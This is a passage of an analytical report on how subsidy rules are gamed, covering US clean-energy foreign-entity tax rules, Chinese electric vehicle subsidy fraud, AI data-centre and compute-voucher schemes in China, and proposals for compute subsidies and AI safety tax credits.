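For projects that begin construction in 2026, the minimum is 40 percent for a power plant and 55 percent for battery storage. Both minimums rise each year, reaching 60 and 75 percent for projects that begin after 2029.

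Suppose that a battery project beginning in 2026 spends $80 million on equipment, including $50 million on cells from a Chinese company. Its ratio is 30/80, or 37.5 percent, which is below the required 55 percent, so it gets no credit. If the whole project costs $100 million and would otherwise earn a 30 percent credit, the developer loses $30 million. To reach 55 percent, the developer must replace $14 million of the Chinese cells with others at the same price.

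The more the non-Chinese cells cost, the fewer Chinese cells the developer has to replace, because each replacement adds more to the non-Chinese total. If they cost 40 percent more than the Chinese cells, the developer needs to replace only $11.9 million worth of Chinese cells. It pays an extra $4.7 million and keeps a credit worth over $30 million. A Chinese supplier can also help a customer qualify by cutting its price.

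The Treasury issued interim guidance on the ratio on 12 February 2026, according to *Treasury and IRS Issue FEOC Material Assistance Guidance* (Maxwell, 2026). FEOC stands for "foreign entity of concern", the industry's usual name for these rules. A developer can use fixed cost shares from existing government tables instead of its actual costs, so it gains nothing by manipulating prices. It can also rely on suppliers' certificates in some circumstances. Mondaq notes several limits on these shortcuts.

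The guidance did less about ownership. Bracewell (2026) says that it clarified some rules on technology licences, but Clean Energy Counsel's *Notice 2026-15* concludes that it did not meaningfully address effective control or the ownership tests. The IRS also asked for suggestions for preventing circumvention, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues Notice on Guidance to Apply Interim Safe Harbors* (2026). A&O Shearman warned that the notice might be the final guidance on material assistance, because the Treasury had issued similar notices on other energy credits and never followed them with the regulations it promised.

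### Effects on energy projects

The clearest effects so far are on financing and paperwork. pv magazine's *Burden of proof* (2026) reported that a certificate of origin was not enough to secure financing for a battery project. The certificate shows where a factory is, but the law also restricts who can own it, so a Chinese company's battery plant in Michigan can fail the test. Buyers have to trust documents from companies further up the supply chain, as they do with used cooking oil. *FEOC compliance doesn't end at signing. Here's where it actually breaks down* (Willis, 2026) raises the related problem of who is responsible for compliance after a developer sells a project.

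The restrictions on equipment apply only to projects that began construction after 2025, which gave developers a reason to start early. Wind and solar projects also had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 to keep their credits. For years the IRS had treated a project as begun once the developer had spent 5 percent of its cost. On a $100 million project, a $5 million equipment order could preserve a $30 million credit.

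In August 2025 the IRS stopped accepting the 5 percent method for wind projects and all but small solar ones, and required physical work instead. A federal court struck down the change on 6 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Vacates IRS Notice 2025-42* (2026). The court held that the IRS had not explained why using the 5 percent method was circumvention, had singled out wind and solar without justification, and had ignored developers who relied on the old rule. Mondaq expected an appeal and thought most developers would keep their existing plans because the deadline was less than a month away.

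*Clean-Energy Projects Face Scrutiny After Tax Credit Rush* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that by late July, investors and buyers were questioning whether the work developers had rushed to start qualified. None of this shows how many projects the foreign-entity rules stopped or how much Chinese equipment they displaced. Some of the change may be reshuffling, since a manufacturer can send non-Chinese cells to projects that need the credit and Chinese cells to projects that started before 2026 or are in other countries. Every claim would then be accurate, but China would sell as many cells as before.

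### Buses that did not exist

China restricted its electric vehicle subsidies after officials documented fraud. In 2015 the national subsidy for even a small electric bus could be 300,000 yuan, and many local governments added their own. In September 2016 the finance ministry accused five manufacturers, mainly bus makers, of illegally taking about 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to Fortune's *China Punishes 5 Auto Firms for Green Car Subsidy Violations* (2016). The next day Fortune (2016) reported that state media had named more than 20 other carmakers, including Nissan and Hyundai, as breaking the rules of the programme, which paid out $4.5 billion a year.

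The ministry said that one of the five, Suzhou Gemsea, had faked the production and sale of 1,131 vehicles and claimed 262 million yuan for them. It said another, Suzhou King Long, had registered 1,683 vehicles before finishing them and claimed 519 million yuan. Inspectors elsewhere found vehicles with missing or undersized batteries, and others that customers or affiliated companies had left parked.

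The government responded by tying payment to use. From 2017, manufacturers could claim subsidies for most vehicles sold to businesses and public bodies only after the vehicles had driven 30,000 kilometres. Cars sold to private buyers were exempt. Under this rule, manufacturers could no longer collect subsidies for buses that sat parked, or for nonexistent buses unless someone also faked the driving data.

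China required some electric vehicles to be driven 30,000 kilometres before it paid their manufacturers a subsidy, so honest manufacturers had to wait for their money. A city bus that covers 150 kilometres a day reaches that distance in 200 days, but a company car that covers 40 kilometres a day takes more than two years. At 6 percent interest, the wait costs the bus maker about 3 percent of the subsidy and the carmaker about 12 percent. In 2018 the government reduced the distance to 20,000 kilometres and began paying part of the subsidy when a vehicle was registered. From 2019 it could recover that advance if the vehicle did not reach 20,000 kilometres within two years.

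The lower distance requirement also made it cheaper to drive a car just to qualify for the subsidy. At 60 kilometres an hour, driving an unwanted car 20,000 kilometres takes about 330 hours. The wages and electricity would probably have cost less than half of the largest car subsidy in 2018, so the rule was more effective against vehicles that existed only on paper than against real ones that nobody needed.

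### Range and battery density

China also raised the technical standards for cars, partly to stop manufacturers from building low-quality cars just for the subsidy. The national payment for a battery-electric car depended on its range in an official test.

| Range in the official test | 2017 (yuan) | 2018 (yuan) | 2019 (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–149 km | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 150–199 km | 36,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
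| 200–249 km | 36,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
| 250–299 km | 44,000 | 34,000 | 18,000 |
| 300–399 km | 44,000 | 45,000 | 18,000 |
| 400 km or more | 44,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |

In 2018, one more kilometre of range could raise an electric car's subsidy by 11,000 yuan. The Chinese government then multiplied the subsidy by a factor for energy density, the energy that a battery pack stores per kilogram. The factor was 0.6 for packs with at least 105 watt-hours per kilogram, 1 from 120, 1.1 from 140 and 1.2 from 160. Cars with packs below 105 received no subsidy.

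These rules favoured batteries containing nickel over lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are heavier for the energy they store but cheaper, longer-lasting and less likely to catch fire. A car with a 300-kilometre range qualified for 54,000 yuan if its battery pack stored 160 watt-hours per kilogram, and 45,000 yuan if it stored 130. Critics predicted that manufacturers would choose batteries to suit the subsidy and neglect safety.

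Lithium iron phosphate's share of the battery capacity installed in Chinese electric vehicles fell from more than 70 percent in 2016 to about a third in 2019, then rose above half in 2021 as the subsidies shrank. The subsidy was only one cause. The share fell partly because cars overtook buses, which mostly used lithium iron phosphate, and it recovered partly because manufacturers learned to fit more of these cells into a pack. It is less clear whether the density rule caused more fires, because the number of electric cars was also growing quickly. In 2020 the government left the density thresholds unchanged.

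### The audits of 2025

In mid-2025, China's industry ministry published an audit of subsidy claims for vehicles from 2016 to 2020, which the country was still settling. The audit disqualified 21,725 vehicles, for which manufacturers had sought 864.9 million yuan (about $121 million), according to The Standard's *China's Chery, BYD may have to repay subsidies after audit finds irregularities*. It covered just over 75,000 cars, and reasons for disqualification included missing operating data and too little mileage, according to KrASIA's *BYD, Chery flagged in EV subsidy audit*. About 29 percent of the audited vehicles failed.

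The 864 million yuan is the total for all manufacturers, although KrASIA attributes all of it to Chery and BYD. Pakistan Today's *Chery and BYD linked to $53 million* gives about 240 million yuan for Chery and 143 million for BYD. Together, the two companies account for 44 percent of the money and, by The Standard's count, nearly 60 percent of the vehicles.

Cars could fail the audit without any fraud. Chery denied making improper claims, saying that it had lacked receipts for cars sold more than five years earlier and that the government had advised it to declare those cars (CarSifu, *Chery denies improper subsidy claims on eco-friendly cars*, 2025). If other manufacturers also submitted cars with incomplete records, the audited cars were probably harder to verify than usual. Unlike the buses that Gemsea invented, a car without driving data may have been in daily use, and one with low mileage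 may have belonged to a business that had little work.

It is also unclear whether anyone will have to repay the money. The audit announced no penalties, but The Standard notes that the government had earlier promised a clawback for vehicles that missed the mileage requirement. SMM's *MIIT reduces new energy subsidies for automakers* (2025) describes the disqualified sums as cuts to the amounts manufacturers had applied for, so some of the money may never have been paid.

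By then China had a newer subsidy, for consumers who trade in old cars and appliances. By 6 August 2025, 10 of the country's 31 provincial-level regions had published audits of their 2024 spending, which found widespread misuse worth millions of yuan, according to Caixin's *Widespread Abuse Found in China's Consumer Goods Subsidies* (2025). The abuses included invented sales, manipulated prices, and the use of other people's identities to get around purchase limits. Millions of yuan is a tiny part of a programme that cost well over 100 billion in 2024, but the audits may have missed some abuse. Inflated prices are especially hard to detect because the product and the sale are both real, so proof of purchase would not reveal the problem. If a shop raises the price of a refrigerator from 5,000 to 6,000 yuan and the government pays 20 percent, the shop collects another 1,000 yuan, 200 from the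 government and 800 from the customer.

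## Subsidies for computing power

After manufacturers claimed subsidies for fake buses, China began paying them only once they proved that a vehicle had been driven a set distance. Some Chinese local governments now similarly ask companies that want subsidies for renting AI chips to prove that they used the chips. AI developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run models. Governments subsidise it because they want more AI research, wider use of AI or less dependence on foreign suppliers.

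| What the government subsidises | Usual criterion | How a claimant could meet it without useful computing |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Money invested, racks installed or jobs created | Put up a data centre that has no customers |
| Chips | Purchase price or rated speed | Install chips that few developers want |
| Electricity | Power used by qualifying chips | Resell the power, or run pointless jobs |
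| Rental | Rent paid, or days of chip use | Rent from an affiliate, or run pointless jobs |

Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, has a rough formula for how much computing gets lost between the building and the finished work, which the Chinese business site Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) reports:

useful computing = rated speed × efficiency × load.

Zhang put the average efficiency of Chinese AI data centres at 0.6 and their average load at 0.5, so they deliver about 30 percent of their rated speed. A subsidy based on rated speed is the same however large these losses are. A subsidy for renting chips is closer to the goal, because somebody has at least decided to rent them, but officials then have to check thousands of transactions instead of a few buildings.

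### Idle data centres in China

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off a boom in data centre construction in China. Local governments offered grants, tax breaks and cheap rent, and companies proposed more than 500 projects in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which summarises a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review. At least 150 data centres were running by late 2024, and many had few customers.

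Industry insiders told the magazine that some companies never planned to make money from computing and used data centres to qualify for subsidised green power or land. Some sold electricity meant for AI back to the grid at a mark-up, they said, while others took loans and tax incentives and left the buildings unused. Reselling the power is re-routing, and building a data centre only to secure cheap land is sham compliance. The evidence is limited to these accounts, and nobody has published a reliable count of such projects.

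Local officials also had targets to meet. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that their superiors judged them on money invested, racks installed and total rated speed, while the companies that use data centres care about hours of chip time and the cost of running models. A centre with no customers could meet all of the officials' targets. In 2024 there were 458 tenders for AI computing projects, and one rural county in Shandong had planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. Many of these officials probably expected customers to come, so the problem looks more like a bad criterion than deliberate fraud. ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* recounts that Xi Jinping complained about the result, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

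### How much is idle

Customers used 36.8 percent of the capacity of China's AI data centres in 2025, or 1.4 billion of about 3.8 billion available chip-hours. This figure, the most widely quoted, comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. A research institute owned by the server maker Inspur puts average use at about 30 percent.

These percentages are hard to compare because the industry uses at least five meanings of utilisation, as Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) explains. The term can mean the share of rack space that holds equipment, the share of time that machines are switched on, how hard the chips work while they run, the share of a training run spent on training rather than waiting or recovering from faults, or the share of capacity that earns money. One centre in western China had filled less than half its racks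 and used less than 30 percent of what it had installed, so it was using under 15 percent of its planned capacity. It could fairly have reported either of the two higher figures as its utilisation.

The same article criticises a figure of 80 percent idle capacity, which spread after JPMorgan quoted it, for lumping ordinary data centres together with those built for AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese sites with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, and calls the idea that China's data centres are empty a lazy assumption. Published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, so any figure for the idle share should be treated with some caution.

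Low use is also weak evidence of gaming, because most of it has other explanations. The commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* by 郭 (Guo, 2026), an economist in Shanghai, breaks down use by chip, owner and size. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are nearly full, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle because developers would have to rewrite their software to use those chips. Among centres with around a thousand chips, the best reach 60 to 85 percent use, while most that are state-owned or in western China reach 25 to 45 percent. Western China has about a third of the country's AI compute but, by market estimates, 11 percent of the demand. Many centres were designed for training large models, but customers now mostly want to run existing ones, which works better close to the users.

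Guo contrasts China's 36.8 percent with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North America. This comparison is misleading because vacancy measures unrented space, and a rented rack can be full of idle chips.

Demand has also recovered since the first reports of empty buildings. The monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from 180,000 yuan to 75,000 by early 2025. In late September 2026 it was 82,500 around Shanghai, according to SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. *量價齊升 陸算力租賃Q1業績狂飆* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that China's market for rented computing power grew by 62 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by nearly 40 percent in six months. Alibaba's chief executive has said that almost no chips in its cloud are idle.

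The 36.8 percent figure, which commentators were still quoting in October 2026, is out of date. China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, according to UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026), so nearly two-thirds of the capacity in June was less than a year old. The new capacity may or may not be more heavily used than the old. Only seven provinces had filled more than three-quarters of their racks. An executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) said that surplus and shortage exist at the same time, which fits the figures better than a glut or a boom alone.

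### Rules on utilisation

The central government responded by restricting new construction. According to ASPI Strategist, it said that data centres should have at least 60 percent utilisation, and that no city should get a new large one while its existing centres were below 50 percent. Sixth Tone describes the first target as getting 60 percent of the country's data centres online, which is a very different demand because a centre can be online and almost unused.

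Large projects now also need approval from Beijing before construction starts, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by Inc. Russia. This is probably the harder rule to game, because an official can refuse a project with no customers before anyone spends money on it. It also requires officials in Beijing to predict demand, which local officials did badly.

A minimum utilisation rate gives data centres a reason to keep chips busy even with useless work. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running it on meaningless calculations for a month would cost about 2,900 yuan, or 3.5 percent of what the same server earns in rent. This would be a cheap way for a centre to keep a permit or subsidy it risked losing. The meter and the chips' own records would show that the server was busy, just as the meters on Northern Ireland's boilers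 showed that the boilers were running.

New projects in the national computing hubs must also cover more than 80 percent of their annual electricity use with renewable power, which they can do by buying certificates. The requirement is a rider because it serves climate and energy policy. Because the target is annual, as with annual matching for hydrogen, a data centre could still run on coal power whenever renewable power was scarce.

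### Cheap power for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese local governments were cutting the electricity bills of some of the largest data centres by up to half. The discounts went to centres using Chinese chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* names the provinces as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips that September, and technology companies had complained that the Chinese replacements used more power.

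The discount makes up for this, but the payment grows with the electricity a chip wastes. Suppose a foreign chip needs 100 kilowatt-hours for a job, a good domestic chip needs 150 and a poor one 200, and power costs 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

| Chip | Power used | Full cost of power | Discount | Operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 100 kWh | 40 yuan | 0 | 40 yuan |
| Domestic, more efficient | 150 kWh | 60 yuan | 30 yuan | 30 yuan |
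| Domestic, less efficient | 200 kWh | 80 yuan | 40 yuan | 40 yuan |

With the electricity discount, the operator still prefers the more efficient domestic chip, but saves only 10 yuan by choosing it, even though the electricity saved is worth 20. A domestic chip can also use up to twice as much electricity as a foreign one before its power bill is higher. If the goal is to build up a domestic chip industry, a fixed payment for each domestic chip would do so without weakening the incentive to choose an efficient one. But the government would also pay for chips that nobody switched on, whereas the discount only benefits data centres that are running.

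An operator with both kinds of chip may also be tempted to run the foreign ones on the discounted electricity. To prevent that, officials would need separate meters or a rule that every chip on the site must be Chinese. China now bars new data centres that receive state money from installing foreign AI chips.

The complaints came from technology groups with plenty of work for their chips, and the chips' high power consumption is enough to explain the complaints, as the Financial Times passage quoted by Trivium China (2025) suggests. ASPI Strategist's view that the discounts are further evidence of weak demand therefore seems doubtful.

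Energy planners may welcome some of the extra consumption. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) argues that Beijing wants data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar power in the west. Chips that use more electricity help absorb that surplus when it is windy, but they add to coal use when the wind drops.

### Shanghai's compute vouchers

Chinese cities and provinces began issuing compute vouchers in 2023. A voucher pays part of a company's rent for AI chips, so the subsidy goes to the user and an empty data centre earns nothing from it. An April 2026 notice from Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济信息化委, 2026) contains the city's current rules and templates for everything an applicant must submit. Most of the rules correspond to a particular way of gaming the subsidy.

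| Rule | What it guards against | What it may distort or miss |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier must be unrelated to the applicant | Re-routing rent through an affiliate | Penalises groups that keep their chips in a subsidiary |
| Only compute counts, and storage, networking and security do not | Relabelling other cloud costs as chip rental | A supplier can charge more for chips and less for storage |
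| The applicant must use the chips for its own models | Renting at a subsidised price and reselling | Discourages sharing spare chips with another firm |
| Logs must show each job to the second | Claims for chips that sat idle | Pointless or slow jobs |
| An auditor must match contracts, invoices and bank receipts | Invented or unpaid invoices | Costs small claimants the most |
| The same spending cannot receive other city funding | Collecting two subsidies for one bill | Little, if the city's records are good |

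The applicant must also list its core research staff and say whether each is a current employee and pays tax in Shanghai, which would make it harder for a shell company to qualify. The applicant has to promise to return the money if inspectors later find a breach.

The requirement for an unrelated supplier probably prevents most of the gaming. Suppose the voucher pays 20 percent of the rent. A company that rents chips it doesn't need from an unrelated supplier loses 80 yuan of every 100 it spends, so nobody would do it for the subsidy. If the company could rent from its own subsidiary, the rent would stay within the group, which would gain the 20 yuan. The two could also raise the subsidy by setting the rent as high as they liked.

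An unrelated supplier can get around this by secretly returning the money. If it takes 100 yuan in rent, provides no computing power and hands back 90, the customer collects 20 from the city and gains 10, and the supplier keeps 10. Bank receipts would show that the customer paid. To find the fraud, an auditor would also have to trace what the supplier did with the money, but the audit template covers only the applicant's accounts.

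### What the logs measure

The notice includes a sample usage form for checking and calculating the subsidy. In the example, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days. The company lists five training jobs, with the start time, end time and number of chips for each. The jobs used a total of 10,190.05 chip-days, or 88.46 percent of what the company rented. At the review, an inspector can pick any line and ask to see the matching entry in the original log.

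The form records precisely how long a job held the chips, but not how hard they worked. The first job held 72 chips for 50.88 days, which the form counts as 3,663 chip-days. The total would be the same if the job had crashed unnoticed on the second day. Zhang's figures for efficiency and load suggest that the difference between time held and work done can be large even when nobody intends to cheat. A separate form covers what each model achieved, but a reviewer would need to know the field well to judge the answers.

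A server with eight A800 chips, the type in the sample form, rented for about 32,000 yuan a month around Beijing in September 2026, according to SMM's *H100 Western Average Price Rises, A100 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Adjusted Upward*. At that price, the company in the example would have paid about 1.54 million yuan. The notice does not specify how the commission calculates the subsidy from use. If it paid 20 percent of the rent for chip-days in use, filling the remaining 1,330 chip-days with pointless jobs would bring in about 35,000 yuan. The company has already paid for those chip-days, so it would only have to start the jobs and pay for electricity if the rent excludes it.

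If the commission instead paid the subsidy on all rent once use passed, say, 80 percent, the payment would jump at that threshold (a "notch"). A company at 78 percent would have a strong reason to run pointless jobs for a couple of days, and one at 88 percent would have none. Paying on rent alone would remove that incentive. It would also subsidize some idle chips, but with a subsidy as low as 20 percent, the company would pay most of the rent on those itself, so the logs may add little protection against waste. They matter more if the subsidy covers most of the rent.

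Officials could ask for better evidence, such as the chips' power draw or copies of the model saved at different stages of training. But a fake job can also draw power, and the saved copies may be a company's most valuable secret.

Companies in one designated AI park instead need a letter in which the park's operator confirms that they are doing well and proposes what share of their rent the city should pay. The operator knows its tenants better than a city official would, but it also wants to keep them, which gives it a reason to write favorable letters.

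### Jiangxi's limits

The inland province of Jiangxi relies more on limiting how much it pays. Under 江西省发展改革委's *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), the provincial development and reform commission's rules in force since August 2026, a voucher covers at most 20 percent of what a company, university or research institute actually paid, up to 1 million yuan a year per applicant. Applicants must have no ties to the supplier. They claim after paying for and using the service, and if they lied, the province can recover the money and exclude them from the scheme.

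The cap limits how much the government can lose to any one false claim, but a large company that has reached it gets no subsidy for renting more chips. The cap applies to each legal entity separately, and the rules do not combine the claims of sister companies. A group that spends 20 million yuan could therefore collect 4 million by renting through four subsidiaries, much as businesses in Northern Ireland installed several small boilers.

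The subsidy also has a minimum payment of 10,000 yuan, which requires 50,000 yuan of spending. The minimum saves officials from processing tiny claims, but it creates a small notch. A laboratory that has spent 45,000 yuan gets nothing, but if it rents another 5,000 yuan of chip time, even time it doesn't need, it gets 10,000 yuan.

If approved claims exceed the year's budget, the province cuts the percentage for everyone. When claims come to twice the budget, each applicant gets 10 percent instead of 20. This keeps spending within the budget, but gaming then reduces the payments to honest claimants. The rule could also help with enforcement, because the province publishes the list of successful applicants and invites objections before it pays, and each company on the list receives slightly more if another is removed. But applicants don't know the rate when they decide how much compute to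 rent, so the voucher does less to encourage new work.

The province can also ask suppliers to confirm that a rental was real, and it threatens to penalize those who give false evidence. These measures address kickbacks more directly than anything in Shanghai's templates, because the fraud requires the supplier's help.

These rules show which abuses worry officials, but they are not evidence that those abuses have happened. No prosecution for compute voucher fraud appears to have been reported. The schemes are new and the sums are small, so there could be little fraud, or few people could have looked for it. China's audits of its consumer trade-in subsidies found invented sales within a year of the spending, which suggests that similar abuse of vouchers would not be surprising.

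Compute companies know how to inflate a transaction. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* describes cloud providers that shared a project, where one did 20 percent of the work but booked all of the revenue to raise its share price. The aim was to mislead investors, but the same paperwork would support a claim for a voucher.

### Tax exemptions and cheap chips elsewhere

More than thirty American states exempt data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, generally requires an investment of at least $150 million and 50 new jobs with above-average pay. These requirements are easy to verify, but they don't depend on what the computers do. A company that spends $1 billion on servers at a tax rate of 6 percent saves $60 million, or $1.2 million for each of the 50 required jobs. It saves again when it replaces the servers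 a few years later.

The more serious doubt is whether the exemption attracts investment that would not have happened anyway. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by companies receiving the exemption would not have come to the state without it. On that estimate, each additional dollar of investment costs the state only about 11 percent more in forgone tax than if all the investment had been additional. But much of this investment would presumably have gone to another state, so it is not additional for the United States. Since the states compete for the same projects, each could judge its exemption a success even if the exemptions together add very little investment nationally.

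India instead subsidises the use of computing power. Under a government programme approved in 2024, private cloud companies bid to supply chips, and approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent them at a discount of up to 40 percent. The tender sets the price, so a supplier and a customer can't agree on an inflated rent as they might with a voucher. Officials choose the users and projects in advance, which should keep out most shell companies, but this requires them to judge proposals, and it is easier to exaggerate a proposal than to falsify a bank receipt. A start-up that rents discounted chips also has the same reason to resell access to them as one in Shanghai.

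In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit, worth 35 percent of the cost of building a chip factory, to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electricity grid. OpenAI argued that this would lower the cost of capital and bring in private investment sooner. The credit would be based on money spent on construction and equipment, as subsidies from many Chinese local governments were, but the owner would still pay 65 percent of the cost, so few companies would build a data centre just for the credit.

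Paying for data centres that companies would have built anyway is a bigger risk than gaming. By the time of the request, American technology companies had announced investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If 90 percent of eligible investment would have happened without the credit, the government would pay $3.50 for each additional dollar of investment. If half would have happened anyway, it would pay 70 cents. Subsidies may be easier to justify for grid parts than for data centres, if manufacturers are limiting investment because they doubt that demand will last. But a transformer factory could collect the credit for equipment it sells to housing estates, and officials would have to decide whether that was a failure or a benefit.

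### Cheaper compute and safety

A subsidy that works exactly as planned makes compute cheaper, and this may not be good for safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who race to build a powerful AI system that could cause a disaster. Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between safety, *x*, and performance, *y*. Its performance is

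*p* = *h* × *y*^β,

and the odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

*z* = *k* × *x*^α / *p*^θ.

The exponents α and β say how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. θ says how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more capable, and *h* and *k* are constants. A developer's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1, unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer loses *d*. If σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, a developer chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

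σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*x* + *y*).

When all developers are alike, a lower price reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. Developers buy more of both kinds of compute when the price drops, and if they multiply both by *c*, the odds of safety change by a factor of *c*^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If θ is 1.5 and the developer doubles both kinds of compute, the chance falls to about 88 percent, because the extra capability creates more risk than the extra safety work removes. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 91 percent. Developers can also change how they divide their compute, so Jensen and colleagues solve the full model by computer.

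A small subsidy for only one developer can make a disaster more likely, but a very large one makes it almost impossible, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. This assumes that the prize is fixed, since a developer that gains from higher performance even without competition might keep pursuing it. Governments would also have other reasons not to ensure that a particular company wins.

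Suppose instead that the subsidy is moderate and one developer gets more performance from its compute than the other. If either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the weaker one is safer when θ is low, because subsidising the stronger one would widen the gap and lead its rival to spend less on safety to keep up. When θ is high, subsidising the stronger developer is better, because a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety. When θ is higher still, it is best to subsidise neither.

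In the model, subsidising the most cautious developer often increases the risk of a disaster. If caution means thinking that safety is harder, the subsidy reduces the risk when only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree strongly about how hard safety is. If they disagree only a little, it can raise or lower the risk. If caution means fearing a disaster more, it is often safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, because a lead eases the pressure on it to cut corners and its cautious rival will not cut many corners to catch up.

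For most of these results, Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many parameter values and found that the pattern held, but they did not prove it, so exceptions may exist between the values they tried. The model also covers only one period, leaves out researchers and data, and assumes a fixed set of developers who know everything about each other. The largest gap is that nobody knows the value of θ. There is good evidence that performance improves with compute in roughly the way the model assumes. There is much less evidence for safety, and it comes from tests on language models far weaker than those of 2026.

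A voucher worth at most 1 million yuan a year will not change a race between the largest developers, but a 35 percent credit for data centres might. Because every company could claim the credit, the model's result for a lower common price applies, and whether the credit made AI safer would depend on θ.

If a government subsidised compute only for safety work, a developer could run the safety jobs it had already planned on the subsidised chips and spend the savings on performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for a discount. Officials would have to measure safety to enforce such a contract, as they would for a tax credit that rewards safety, and a log of chip-days would not help them measure it.

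## Tax credits and other rewards for AI safety

Because safety is hard to measure, most proposals to reward safety work would pay for something easier to observe, such as a developer's safety spending.

The most detailed public proposal is the *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would give developers a tax credit worth 25 percent of what they invest in security research and responsible development. Eight areas would qualify: security against attacks, alignment with human values, safety (robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), transparency, governance, fairness, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. A developer would have to spend more on these areas than in the previous year, publish its findings (redacted where security requires), and maintain a public policy on managing the risks of its models. The credit would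 expire after ten years.

The group argues that commercial pressure pushes safety work aside. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader framework. It argues that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because they keep the profits while everyone shares the risk of a disaster. The framework would offer one tax credit for safety research and another for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft, eligible spending would include staff training, alignment research, testing against attacks,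 and work on explaining how models reach their decisions. The draft also included tax surcharges for developers that failed to meet safety standards.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) adds rewards other than tax credits, such as priority for federal contracts and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. Arbel's case is partly political, since a Congress reluctant to restrict AI companies may still be willing to pay them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes rewarding developers with legal protection. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that volunteered, and certification would shield those developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

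None of these proposals appears to have become law. In March 2025 Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was about to press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget package, but the package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed without it. No bill for a safety credit seems to have followed. FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach* describes the closest bill, which would create a 30 percent credit for training workers in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would cover classes on AI ethics but not safety research.

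Nobody appears to have proposed tradable safety credits, certificates for units of safety that other firms would have to buy. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) comes closest, with tradable permits for large training runs. A developer with good safety evaluations would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing. For example, a run might need 1,000 permits at $100,000 each before adjusting for safety. If a better evaluation lowered the developer's multiplier from 1.2 to 0.8, the developer would need 800 permits instead of 1,200 and save $40 million. A developer with a run ten times as large would save $400 million from the same result, so the largest developers would gain most from a flattering evaluation.

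*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market-based limit on computation to encourage efficiency, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens.

### What the 25 percent credit would pay

Suppose that a developer spends $100 million on safety research one year. The next year it does the same work, but raises its reported safety spending to $150 million by including $50 million of product security, such as protecting customers' accounts, which it used to book as ordinary engineering. A 25% tax credit would give it $37.5 million if the credit covered all qualifying spending, or $12.5 million if it covered only the increase. In the second case, it would get nothing without the reclassification, because its spending would not have risen.

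The group's memo does not settle which version applies, but *AI Security Tax Incentives*, a fuller explanation by Haykel, gives a fictional developer with $40 million of qualifying spending a credit of 25 percent of the full amount, or $10 million. The formula does not subtract the previous year's spending, which determines only whether a developer qualifies. On this formula, the gain in the example is $37.5 million. Yet Haykel also writes that the rule on previous spending is meant to reward new investment instead of subsidising existing work, and only a credit on the increase in spending would do that.

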